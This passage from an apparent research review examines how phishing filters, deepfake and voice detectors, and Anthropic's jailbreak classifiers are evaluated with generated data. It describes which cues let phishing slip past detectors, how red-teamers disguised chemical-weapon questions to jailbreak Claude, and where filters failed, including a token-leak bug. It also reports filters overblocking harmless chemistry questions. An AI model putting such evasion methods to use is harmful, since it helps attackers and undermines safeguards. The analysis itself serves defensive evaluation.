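To find out what the detectors were reacting to, Chen and colleagues looked for eight kinds of wording in the emails. They did this for the free rewrites, comparing the phishing that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with the phishing they caught. They also took the phishing that SecureNet caught from five of the generators, and compared the emails that PhishingV3 missed with those it caught too. Three cues were consistently rarer in the missed emails. The table gives the gap in percentage points, as a range over the detectors or generators:

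| Cue | Free rewrites: rarer in missed emails by | Five generators: rarer in PhishingV3's misses by |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 15–16 | 23–41 |
| Login or account | 36–38 | 17–34 |
| Request to submit information | 32–39 | 17–28 |

A conversational tone made little difference, less than 4 points for any generator, and there was no consistent gap in either comparison for instructions to visit a link. These two detectors seem to depend on wording that explicitly pressures readers or tells them what to hand over, and much less on good grammar or a friendly tone.

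Among the free rewrites, the emails that SecureNet missed still pressured the reader and tended to score higher for scarcity than those it caught. In a randomly chosen pair of one missed and one caught email, the missed one has the higher score about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. An email can create pressure without using the word "urgent", for example by saying that the last two places on a bonus scheme close at noon.

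These are associations, and a tester could check them fairly easily by adding an urgent sentence to a missed email and resubmitting it. Some of the misses may not be errors, because free rewriting can remove the harmful request along with the cue. Chen and colleagues say the rewrites preserve the intent and the requested action. But they don't publish the rewritten and generated phishing emails, because of the risk of misuse, so other researchers can't easily check the labels.

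The cues don't explain SecureNet's 7.4% either. Chen and colleagues left DeepSeek out of the comparison across generators because the two groups of emails differed too much in size.

### Shortcuts in the test emails

A generated test set can contain a *shortcut*, a property that separates phishing from legitimate mail in the set but not in a real inbox. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven language models as email agents that decide whether to follow the links in a message. The benchmark has 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated the text of all of them, and the phishing emails contain real malicious links. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the sender's domain matches the link's domain.

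Legitimate emails can link to a domain other than the sender's, as when colleagues share Google Docs links from company addresses or calendar invitations point to Zoom. Litvak acknowledges this and measured the effect. When prompted to compare the two domains, the agents blocked 7.4% of the legitimate emails whose domains matched and 54.0% of those whose domains didn't. Only 16 legitimate emails had mismatched domains, so Litvak generated 100 more. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of the new emails and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%, though their false-alarm rates on the main benchmark were 3.8% and 1.1%.

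The domain-matching shortcut also inflates the catch rate. Litvak identifies 73 phishing emails in which the sender and the link share a domain. If these are the only phishing emails with matching domains, a rule that blocks every mismatch would catch 92.7% of the phishing emails with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, without reading the text. GPT-4o-mini with the domain-matching prompt caught 93.7%, with more false alarms. It caught only 30.1% of the 73 emails with matching domains. Registering such a domain costs an attacker about $10 a year.

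Wording, as well as matching domains, can give away which emails in this benchmark are legitimate. Litvak's instructions for the legitimate emails forbade urgent language and requests for verification or credentials. Chen and colleagues found similar cues missing from the phishing emails that detectors let through. Real banks sometimes ask customers to verify something quickly, and a filter never tested on such emails may block them in use.

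PhishFuzzer, a collection by Toth and colleagues, starts from real emails and so avoids some of this. But 3,000 of its 3,300 seed emails come from public collections that had lost many of their links and attachment names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in the missing fields. Phishing variants may use only look-alike or invented domains, while spam and legitimate variants may use a company's real domain. Toth and colleagues chose this rule because standard checks on the sender would catch a forged official address, but it makes the domain a strong clue to the label.

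When the models received the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, the number of phishing emails that Qwen classified as valid fell from 1,190 to 882. Gemini's fell from 33 to 13, and the number of valid emails it classified as phishing fell from 398 to 215. Such details probably help with real mail too, but it is hard to tell how much from this set, because a model invented most of them under rules that depended on whether the email was labelled phishing or valid.

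Invented details can also deprive a filter of information it would have in real use. In *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for email agents, every organisation, person and domain is fictional and every link is a harmless placeholder. This protects real companies and users, but it means a filter can't look up a link's history or check whether the sender belongs to a known company. PiMRef compares emails with a knowledge base, so its low scores in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues may partly reflect missing information.

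Generated phishing can also be unusually well researched. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to write emails based on people's public social media posts, and compared them with targeted phishing drawn from 6,000 emails reported to an anti-phishing organisation. Depending on the model, between 75% and 92% of the generated emails were personalised, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. Testing a filter on such emails helps prepare for a kind of attack that may become common, but they aren't representative of the phishing people were reporting.

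### Refusals and hand-picked emails

Safety training makes many language models less likely to write phishing emails, which affects the makeup of test sets. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3 to write emails impersonating trusted American brands. The researchers read the roughly 300 emails this produced and kept only 88, 43 from GPT-4o and 45 from Llama 3. Many of the others didn't convincingly imitate phishing, which the researchers attribute to the models' safeguards.

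They then tried 30 combinations of classifier, text features and preprocessing on the 88 emails. The combinations caught between 46.6% and 100% of them. The test included no legitimate emails written by a language model, so a classifier that flagged everything a language model wrote would also have scored 100%.

Discarding weak generated emails is reasonable, since some may be refusals by the model rather than attacks. But people may keep the emails that look most like phishing they already know, and those are probably the easiest to catch. Eskandarian and colleagues used a language model to score each generated email for urgency, suspicious links, pressure to click and other familiar signs, then used the combined score to filter out doubtful examples. The remaining emails should be rich in the cues that SecureNet and PhishingV3 rely on. This could be one reason why their LSTM caught 96.5%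 of the generated phishing.

Refusals also affect which models a tester's emails come from. In *GuardPhish* (2026), the openly available model Phi-3 gave a substantive answer to 98.5% of requests for phishing emails, while Llama 3.1 had a low response rate for every type of phishing. A tester who collects whatever the models will write therefore gets emails mostly from the compliant ones. This is partly realistic, because attackers would use compliant models too. But attackers can also get around refusals by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces or by training a model on phishing, and the resulting emails may read quite differently.

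### What one generator's emails can establish

If DeepSeek's emails are valid attacks, SecureNet's 7.4% score on them is a serious problem whatever it scores on other generators' emails, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can simply use DeepSeek. When attackers can adapt, a filter's score on the generator it handles worst matters more than its average across all generators.

Testers can also use a generator to measure the effect of a single change. For example, they can use the same generator and seeds throughout, remove the urgent wording from half the emails, and count how many more of those get past the filter. The result is limited to that generator's style of writing, but it separates the effect of the wording from the other differences there would be between two collections of emails.

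A good score on one generator's emails doesn't show that a filter will do well on another's. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 on Llama's emails, not far below its 0.78 on human-written mail. A tester who then tried Ministral would have got 0.64 again and might have wrongly concluded that the filter works across generators, when it scored 0.35 or lower on each of the other four. Testing on a held-out generator is therefore as necessary for email as it is for generated images and video, and one held-out generator may not be enough.

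Testing with a single generator can't show which of two filters is better either, given how often their order changed in the table. If a filter does badly on machine-written phishing, the tester can't attribute that to machine authorship without also testing legitimate emails from the same generator. Ideally, the generator would rewrite real phishing and real legitimate emails with the same prompts and the same rules for links and domains. If the filter then flags many of the legitimate rewrites, it may be reacting to the generator's style rather than to the attack.

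None of these tests measures the filter's miss rate on live mail. Even with statistical correction, estimating that rate requires a sample of real attacks.

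## How well do deepfake detectors handle generators they have not seen?

Testers can make deepfakes with the same tools attackers use, whereas a tester's phishing email only imitates what an attacker might write. A tester who asks Google's Veo for a video of an official at a podium gets the same kind of video that someone spreading disinformation would post. The tester also knows the video is fake, and it remains fake when blurred or compressed, while an image of the digit 5 may no longer show a 5 after blurring.

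Testers don't know which generators attackers use or what attackers make with them. Deepfake detectors estimate whether an image, video or voice is synthetic, not whether it is harmful, and plenty of synthetic video is made for advertising or as a joke.

### What AUROC measures

Most studies of these detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for an alarm moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, with ties counted as half:

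$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{fake}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{fake}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real videos score 0.5 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in five of the six fake-real pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, or 83 on the 0 to 100 scale that many papers use. A detector that scores at random ranks the fake higher in half the pairs, so 50 means chance. Below 50, the detector tends to score real videos higher than fake ones.

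Unlike the Matthews correlation coefficient, AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes in the test set. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms in live use.

### Holding generators back

Testing a detector on generators left out of its training can still overstate its accuracy if the training generators are newer than the test generators. Kan and colleagues found this temporal bias in malware tests.

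A stricter design tests detectors on generators in order of release. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, use a benchmark called AI-GenBench, which sorts 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into nine groups of four. They train a detector on the first group and test it on the second, then add the second group to the training data and test on the third, and so on. The main metric is the average AUROC on the next group. They also retest the detector on older groups, because a detector can lose its ability to spot old fakes as it learns new ones.

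### DF26

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on recent video generators. The detectors were published in 2025 and 2026, but all nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with swapped or altered faces. The training data therefore came out about seven years before the generators used in the test.

The benchmark has 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each clip from four frames, and video generators used the description to produce matching clips. Three openly available generators also made versions that start from the real clip's first frame. This gave 2,420 fakes from seven generators. All clips are silent, last five seconds and have the same resolution.

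DFD-FCG, which scored 94.3 on the existing benchmark Celeb-DF++, scored 49.8 on DF26. PwTF-DVD fell from 92.3 to 63.1. The best of the nine, GenD-PE, fell from 89.9 to 69.7. The table gives their AUROC on some of the generators, along with the share of fakes that people recognised in a separate study with an estimated 118 participants:

| Generator | DFD-FCG | PwTF-DVD | GenD-PE | Fakes that people recognised |
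|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 66.5 | 76.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 71.0 | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 29.6 | 26.7 | 76.6 | 47.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 88.3 | 75.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 76.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 58.4 | 92.9 | 58.6 | 52.1% |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 61.1 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 25.2% |

DFD-FCG scored 49.8 overall, about what guessing would give, because its errors on some generators roughly cancel out its successes on others. On Grok it scored 20.5, so reversing its output would give 79.5. It detects some difference between the real clips and Grok's but tends to label them the wrong way round. Perhaps a detector trained on old, flawed face swaps classifies very clean pictures as real, though Shykula and colleagues didn't test this.

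People flagged 52.6% of the fake clips but only 24.0% of the real ones. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would flag both kinds equally often, so Shykula and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they describe the 52.6% as barely above chance. By that standard, the only fakes people couldn't tell from real clips were those LTX made from a first frame, of which they flagged 25.2%. All three detectors in the table did better than chance on those clips. People did best on Grok's clips, where DFD-FCG did worst. So a tester can't judge by eye which fakes a detector will miss.

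### A new generator or a new kind of fake?

DF26's generators are newer than the training data, and they synthesise the whole scene, whereas the training fakes alter a face in real footage. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) help separate the effects of these two differences in *SynthForensics*. They used eight open video generators to make 20,445 clips based on 1,363 real videos, and people checked every clip for visible faults.

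When Leotta and colleagues replaced the altered videos in FaceForensics++ with fully synthetic ones, the scores of twelve detectors built for altered faces fell by 13 to 55 points, with an average drop of 27. FTCN's score fell from 99.7 to 44.8. Three detectors designed for synthetic video also did poorly, scoring between 41 and 71.

Leotta and colleagues then trained nine of the face detectors from scratch on four of the generators and tested them on the other four. Seven of the nine scored 94–99 on the generators they had trained on and 88–99 on the held-out ones, with none losing more than 7 points. On older benchmarks of altered faces, six of those seven scored only 54–65. Scores therefore fell much more on a different kind of fake than on fakes of the same kind from a new generator.

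However, differences in file format may have helped the detectors with the held-out generators, because Leotta and colleagues trained and tested them on the generators' unprocessed output. They also made a version of the data with uniform encoding to remove these differences, but didn't use it for this experiment.

Shykula and colleagues got less consistent results when they retrained GenD-PE on one open generator at a time. Training on HunyuanVideo raised its score on Grok from 66.5 to 96.8 and on Veo from 76.6 to 95.6, but slightly lowered its score on Kling. Training on Wan 2.2 barely changed the average over all generators, and training on LTX lowered it. Developers can't easily predict which new generator will help a lot, and this is a reason to train on many.

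Scores also depend on which real videos are used in the test. DFD-FCG scored 86.6 on synthetic clips when the real ones came from FaceForensics++, 82.6 when they came from another collection, and 77.1 when they were unrelated celebrity footage. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), reports similar results for images. The detector SAFE was right 88.4% of the time on images from unseen models but only 58.6% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of content. For CoDA, a newer detector, the figures were 91.0% and 77.7%.

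### Detecting the file format

A detector can also score well without detecting synthesis. GenImage, a large benchmark with eight image generators, takes its real images from ImageNet. These are JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, and they vary in size. The fakes are PNG files, which lose none, and each generator produces only one size. A detector can therefore separate real images from fakes by traces of JPEG compression or resizing, much as the malware detector in an earlier example partly learned to recognise an app store.

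In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors use JPEG compression to tell real images from fakes. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet50, on each generator's part of GenImage, then lightly compressed the fakes in the test set, at JPEG quality 95. Average accuracy across generators was only 53.9%, because the detectors now classified most of the fakes as real.

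This result could also arise because compression destroys the traces that a generator leaves. Grommelt and colleagues showed that this can't be the full explanation by compressing real photographs, which have no such traces. Compression alone made the detector trained on Midjourney's images more likely to classify these photographs as real. It classified 80.5% of uncompressed face photographs as real, compared with 94.8% at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60.

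They then rebuilt the training set so that real and fake images had the same compression and similar sizes. This left about 75,000 of the 320,000 images. Even so, ResNet50's average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, and a second classifier's rose from 74.1% to 85.8%. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion did about 7 points worse on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. The original benchmark had overstated detectors' accuracy on generators with matching image sizes, and had trained detectors to rely on compression and size, which made them less accurate on the other generators.

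Matching formats doesn't remove every shortcut. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs from the one that supplies GenImage's real images, so a detector might learn the difference in style between the two.

### Forty-two generators and 36 distortions

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition dataset built to control for these differences. It contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators. The organisers wrote prompts from descriptions of the real images and matched the generated images to the real ones in resolution, shape and JPEG quality.

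They gave entrants images from 20 open generators for training and kept most of the strongest open models and all the commercial ones for later stages. The two final test sets each had about 2,500 images from ten generators. Half of the images, real and fake, went through one to five random distortions. Across the whole competition there were 36 types, from blurring and cropping to attacks that erase watermarks. These are the average AUROCs for six of the 20 teams that submitted valid final entries:

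| Team | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV | 99.7 | 97.2 |
| Ant International | 99.7 | 97.2 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| vincentlc | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| Reagvis Labs | 94.5 | 86.0 |
| Shallow Real | 99.5 | 83.4 |

The top scores are far better than those on DF26, but they don't show how well a detector handles unseen generators. The rules allowed extra training data, and MICV trained on images from the commercial Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana families, which also appear in the final tests. Reagvis Labs trained only on the official data, so its scores of 94.5 and 86.0 are probably a better guide to performance on unseen generators. Its models were also much smaller than Ant International's, which may account for part of the gap between their scores.

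The teams' results differed more on distorted images than on images from new generators. Shallow Real nearly matched the winners on undistorted images but finished 14 points behind them on distorted ones. In the tests by Leotta and colleagues, heavy video compression reduced the average score of 15 detectors from 68 to 45. A test that uses files straight from the generator therefore omits much of the distortion that fakes undergo before people see them.

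### Fakes that people had posted

Testers can avoid guessing what attackers make by collecting fakes that are already in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. Leading open-source detectors had a lower AUROC on this material than on earlier benchmarks, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall of that size takes a nearly perfect detector almost to chance. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

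Such a collection is closer to real attacks than DF26 is, but it usually doesn't record which generator made each fake. This makes it hard to tell whether a detector failed because of the generator, the compression, the language or something else.

Detectors have since improved on this benchmark. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the April 2026 version of a detector from their own company, BitMind. It scored 91.5 on the images and 82.2 on the videos. The best commercial detectors had previously scored 90 and 79, and the best open-source ones 56 and 63. But the fakes in the benchmark date from 2024, and the detector may have learned from newer generators, so these scores don't show how it would handle generators released after it.

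Despite its video score of 82.2, the detector caught only 24% of the fake videos when its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one video in 100 were fake, about four in five of its alarms at that threshold would be wrong.

Miyachi and Uys also compared successive versions of their detector on generators that were missing from the oldest version's training data. The newest version scored 90.2 on images, up from 84.2, and 93.6 on video, up from 86.4. Since the newer versions' training data may have included some of those generators, the gains mainly show that updating the training data helps.

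### Cloned voices

Voice-fraud researchers have run shared tests, called ASVspoof, since 2015. In the fifth edition, the training and evaluation data have no speakers or generation methods in common. According to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), the training data has 400 speakers and eight attack algorithms, while the evaluation data has 737 speakers, 16 algorithms and 680,774 recordings. About 80% of those recordings are fake, so a detector that labeled every recording fake would be about 80% accurate.

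*A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) reports that none of the 16 algorithms appears in the training data. In the "closed" version of the task, entrants may use only the official training data and no pretrained models. This makes the attacks unseen in a much stricter sense than in the image competition, although a company building a real detector would not limit itself this way.

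*ASVspoof 5* (2024) goes beyond ordinary voice cloning by including attacks tuned to fool substitute detectors and speaker-verification systems, so its test combines held-out generators with a search for errors. It reports that the baseline systems, all top performers in recent years, did relatively poorly, and that most entries beat them, some by a wide margin.

They also found that many developers had neglected to calibrate their detectors, that is, to make the scores correspond to real probabilities. Suppose a detector gives genuine voices scores around 0.1 and familiar fakes scores around 0.9, but fakes from a new generator only around 0.3. Its AUROC on the new fakes could still be nearly 100, because they score higher than the genuine voices. But with the alarm threshold at 0.5, the detector would miss almost all of them.

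*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) criticises the fifth edition because its organisers have not fully disclosed how they made the attacks, which makes results harder to reproduce. But the secrecy also has an advantage, because developers can't train on methods they don't know about.

### Generators against detectors

A fixed set of fakes becomes outdated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called GenAI in which teams that submit generators compete against teams that submit detectors, or "discriminators". NIST (2025) calls this a cat-and-mouse game. THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) explains that finding the best generators requires the best detectors, and vice versa.

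NIST began with a text pilot in 2024 and published the results in June 2025. An image pilot followed. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) limits it to wholly generated images, which excludes real photographs that were only sharpened or resized with AI. NIST planned to launch a new text challenge in October 2026, with a third role for people who write prompts, and its schedule lists image and audio challenges as coming soon.

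New generators can enter each round, so the test stays current as long as strong teams take part. But a detector's score depends on the generators it faces, so its average could rise from one round to the next because the generators were weaker. To measure progress, NIST would need to keep some generators the same across rounds. As with phishing filters, the worst score against any single generator may matter more than the average.

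Volunteers may also try less hard than criminals to evade a detector. BitMind's detector comes from a similar competition that pays participants for fakes and for detectors that catch them. Miyachi and Uys report that the organisers refresh the test material about every four hours, so a team whose detector falls behind soon loses income.

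## How are the filters that guard AI models tested with generated attacks?

Filters that guard AI models are harder to test than deepfake detectors. Anyone can make a deepfake for a test cheaply and without harm, but the most important inputs for these filters are requests for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and answers that supply it. Genuine requests of this kind are rare, and paying people to write thousands of correct answers would be slow and dangerous.

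Safety training teaches a language model to refuse many of these requests, but users find prompts that get around it, known as *jailbreaks*. A filter is a separate check. An input filter scores the user's message. An output filter scores the answer while the model is still writing it, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off once a score passes a threshold θ. If s_t is the score at token t, the filter blocks the answer when

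$$\max_t s_t > \theta$$

Every token is another chance of a false alarm. In a sample of 1,000 live exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, answers averaged about 607 tokens.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic trained mostly on generated text to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic focused on these because a non-expert would need correct answers at many steps to make a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

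### From written rules to training examples

The pipeline starts from a list of rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution:

1. Write down what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Requests for a fake ID also count as harmless here, because this filter's only job is to stop chemical weapons.
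2. Have a language model write queries that cover all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. The model is a *helpful-only* version, which has had no training to refuse.
3. Use another language model to find and remove refusals. Even a helpful-only model refuses sometimes, and a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would mislead the classifier.
4. Translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known attacks, and combine these changes. Each variant keeps its original label.
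5. Optionally, have a language model invent new attacks. It receives descriptions of known techniques, outlines a whole conversation and then fills in each stage.
6. Add harmless queries and answers from outside contractors, and train the classifiers.

The attacks from step 5 needed filtering. Many drew something harmful out of the target model without answering the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the target's answer overlapped enough with the helpful-only model's answer. They also added about as many harmless conversations on the same dangerous topics, such as one about whether international law bans chemical weapons. They didn't always use this step, and when they did, its output made up less than 2% of the training examples.

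Including training examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained other harmless text. This is probably because developers have to set the blocking threshold high enough to let ordinary users through. A filter that can't distinguish chemistry homework from weapons research needs a very high threshold, so it misses more attacks.

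### The held-out generated test

To test the filters, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of attack techniques, some from published research and others from Anthropic's own testing. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques not in the training data.

They also checked that the disguised questions worked as attacks. They dropped any question that couldn't get a harmful answer out of the helpful-only model. They also dropped any whose answer differed too much from the answer to the plain question, since the disguise had then changed the meaning. This check on label preservation is stricter than the ones in most of the phishing studies.

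An automatic grader decided whether each attack succeeded. It compared the answer with a list of key topics drawn from several helpful-only answers. If those answers cover α topics on average, an attack succeeds only if its answer covers at least

$$\max(2, \lceil \alpha/4 \rceil)$$

of them, and a language model also has to confirm that it addresses the question. With α at 9, three topics are enough.

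Claude refused 14% of the attempts without the filters, and the filtered system refused over 95%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports the same result as a drop in the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it gives the number of generated prompts as 10,000.

That is a large improvement, and the details of the test cast little doubt on it, but they do affect how well the 95% applies to other attacks. All the attempts were versions of the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their generated collection, and if this included the held-out attacks, the result slightly overstates how well the filters work. The held-out attacks were also more clearly new to the input filter than to the output filter, which reads only answers. In a related experiment, output filters did better on held-out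 attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar disguises degraded the model's answers and made them look more suspicious.

### Which harmless questions?

The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 conversations, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. The cost was much higher for people who ask about chemistry:

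| Harmless inputs | Additional refusals or false alarms |
|---|---|
| Random Claude conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| Real users' chemistry questions to a chatbot | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark | 26% |

A random sample of traffic contains few questions from chemists, so a filter can raise almost no false alarms on it while still blocking a quarter of hard but harmless chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

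### The human test covered a different system

Sharma and colleagues also report a test in which people attacked the filters for money. It is tempting to read the two results together, as if humans had confirmed the 95%, but the people attacked an earlier prototype:

| | Human test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
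| Machine-invented attacks in the training data | Yes | No |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Detail needed for a success | Half that of an unguarded model | About a quarter |

The 44% refusal rate matters most, because a filter that turns away nearly half of all ordinary conversations is much easier to make robust, and no company could sell access to a model behind it. Machine-generated attacks helped the prototype but not the later system. In early experiments for that system, the "harmless" conversations that came with the attacks were too similar to the harmful categories and interfered with training.

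Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its target questions. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that interval. Participants submitted 113 reports. Even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's, no report got answers to all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all the reports that person submitted.

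Replaying a sample of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system gives a fairer picture of what the filters added:

| Version | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Claude with safety training | 14% |
| With an input filter added | 2% |
| With input and output filters | 0.5% |

Of the human-written prompts, 84% failed even against a model with no safeguards, so it would be misleading to credit the filters with stopping 99.5% of human attacks. People trying to get a question through had often changed it so much that the answer was no longer harmful. Such cases were removed from the generated test beforehand. This is why an unguarded model is useful to testers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers in the United States and Britain received versions ranging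 from completely unprotected to fully protected.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed the participants' prompts against improved filters, which were built by the same method as those in the generated test but with rules like the prototype's. Fewer succeeded, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic was only about 1.74%. This replay is the closest thing to a link between the two tests, but the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype, so the comparison favours the improved filters.

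### What people found that the generated test had not

During the human test, an error in the software surrounding the classifier led to a report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test that ran only the classifier on a stored set of attacks would have counted all of these cases as successes for the filter.

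Sharma and colleagues used generated attacks to study how much an answer reveals before the filter cuts it off. They took about 10,000 attacks on the later system, which blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that the output filter had stopped, they cut the text at the exact token where the filter's score passed the threshold. In 117 cases, the part that a user would already have seen was harmful. This simulation is valuable, but it assumes that the answer stops when the score passes the threshold, and the software error had made that assumption false.

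In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of Claude guarded by filters to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it and spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours. For the first five days, nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

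The demonstration, which covered the same subject as the generated test, suggests that Sharma and colleagues were too optimistic about the filters. No single transformation in the generated test had obtained answers to all ten questions, and they took this as a sign that the filters would also resist universal jailbreaks. The demonstration produced one universal method in 300,000 chats, so a fixed set of 5,681 attempts could easily contain nothing like it. People also learned from each failure, whereas the generated attacks did not change in response to the filter.

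The participants had some help that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. The grader was slightly unreliable. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic also found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if graded again. Participants usually resubmitted, but in an automatic test nobody is there to notice these errors.

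### The next version

Further attacks showed that the filters' main weakness was in their design. The input filter read only the question and the output filter read only the answer, so they could miss an exchange that looked harmful only when the question and answer were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer in the context of the question.

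This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they next put a cheap classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. In the final version the cheap classifier is a *linear probe*. It takes the numbers that Claude computes internally while writing an answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm. If the probe's score z_probe is high enough, a second classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is

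$$0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

People attacked every version. Cunningham and colleagues count a *high-risk* failure when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk failures | Attack queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
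| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest failure rate, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But that rate is based on only one failure in 198,000 queries. If the final version were no better than the separate filters, testers would expect 3.7 failures in that many queries, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the queries as independent, which they aren't. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer versions combined, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the separate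 filters' rate. For the two-stage and final versions, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward and showed participants sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made failures easier to find.

Counting the failures found in a bounty programme also leaves out those found elsewhere. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

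The reduction in refusals is less dramatic than the 87% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. The table compares systems that Cunningham and colleagues ran themselves, and there the drop is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Some of the refused traffic may also have been real attacks, so the 0.05% is not strictly a false-alarm rate. The saving in computation is much clearer, as the final version adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

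A filter with a low average error rate can still make silly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, just after the release of the later model Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" made its safeguards switch the user to a weaker model. A generated test seems like the obvious remedy, because a language model can write thousands of harmless biology questions at almost no cost or risk.

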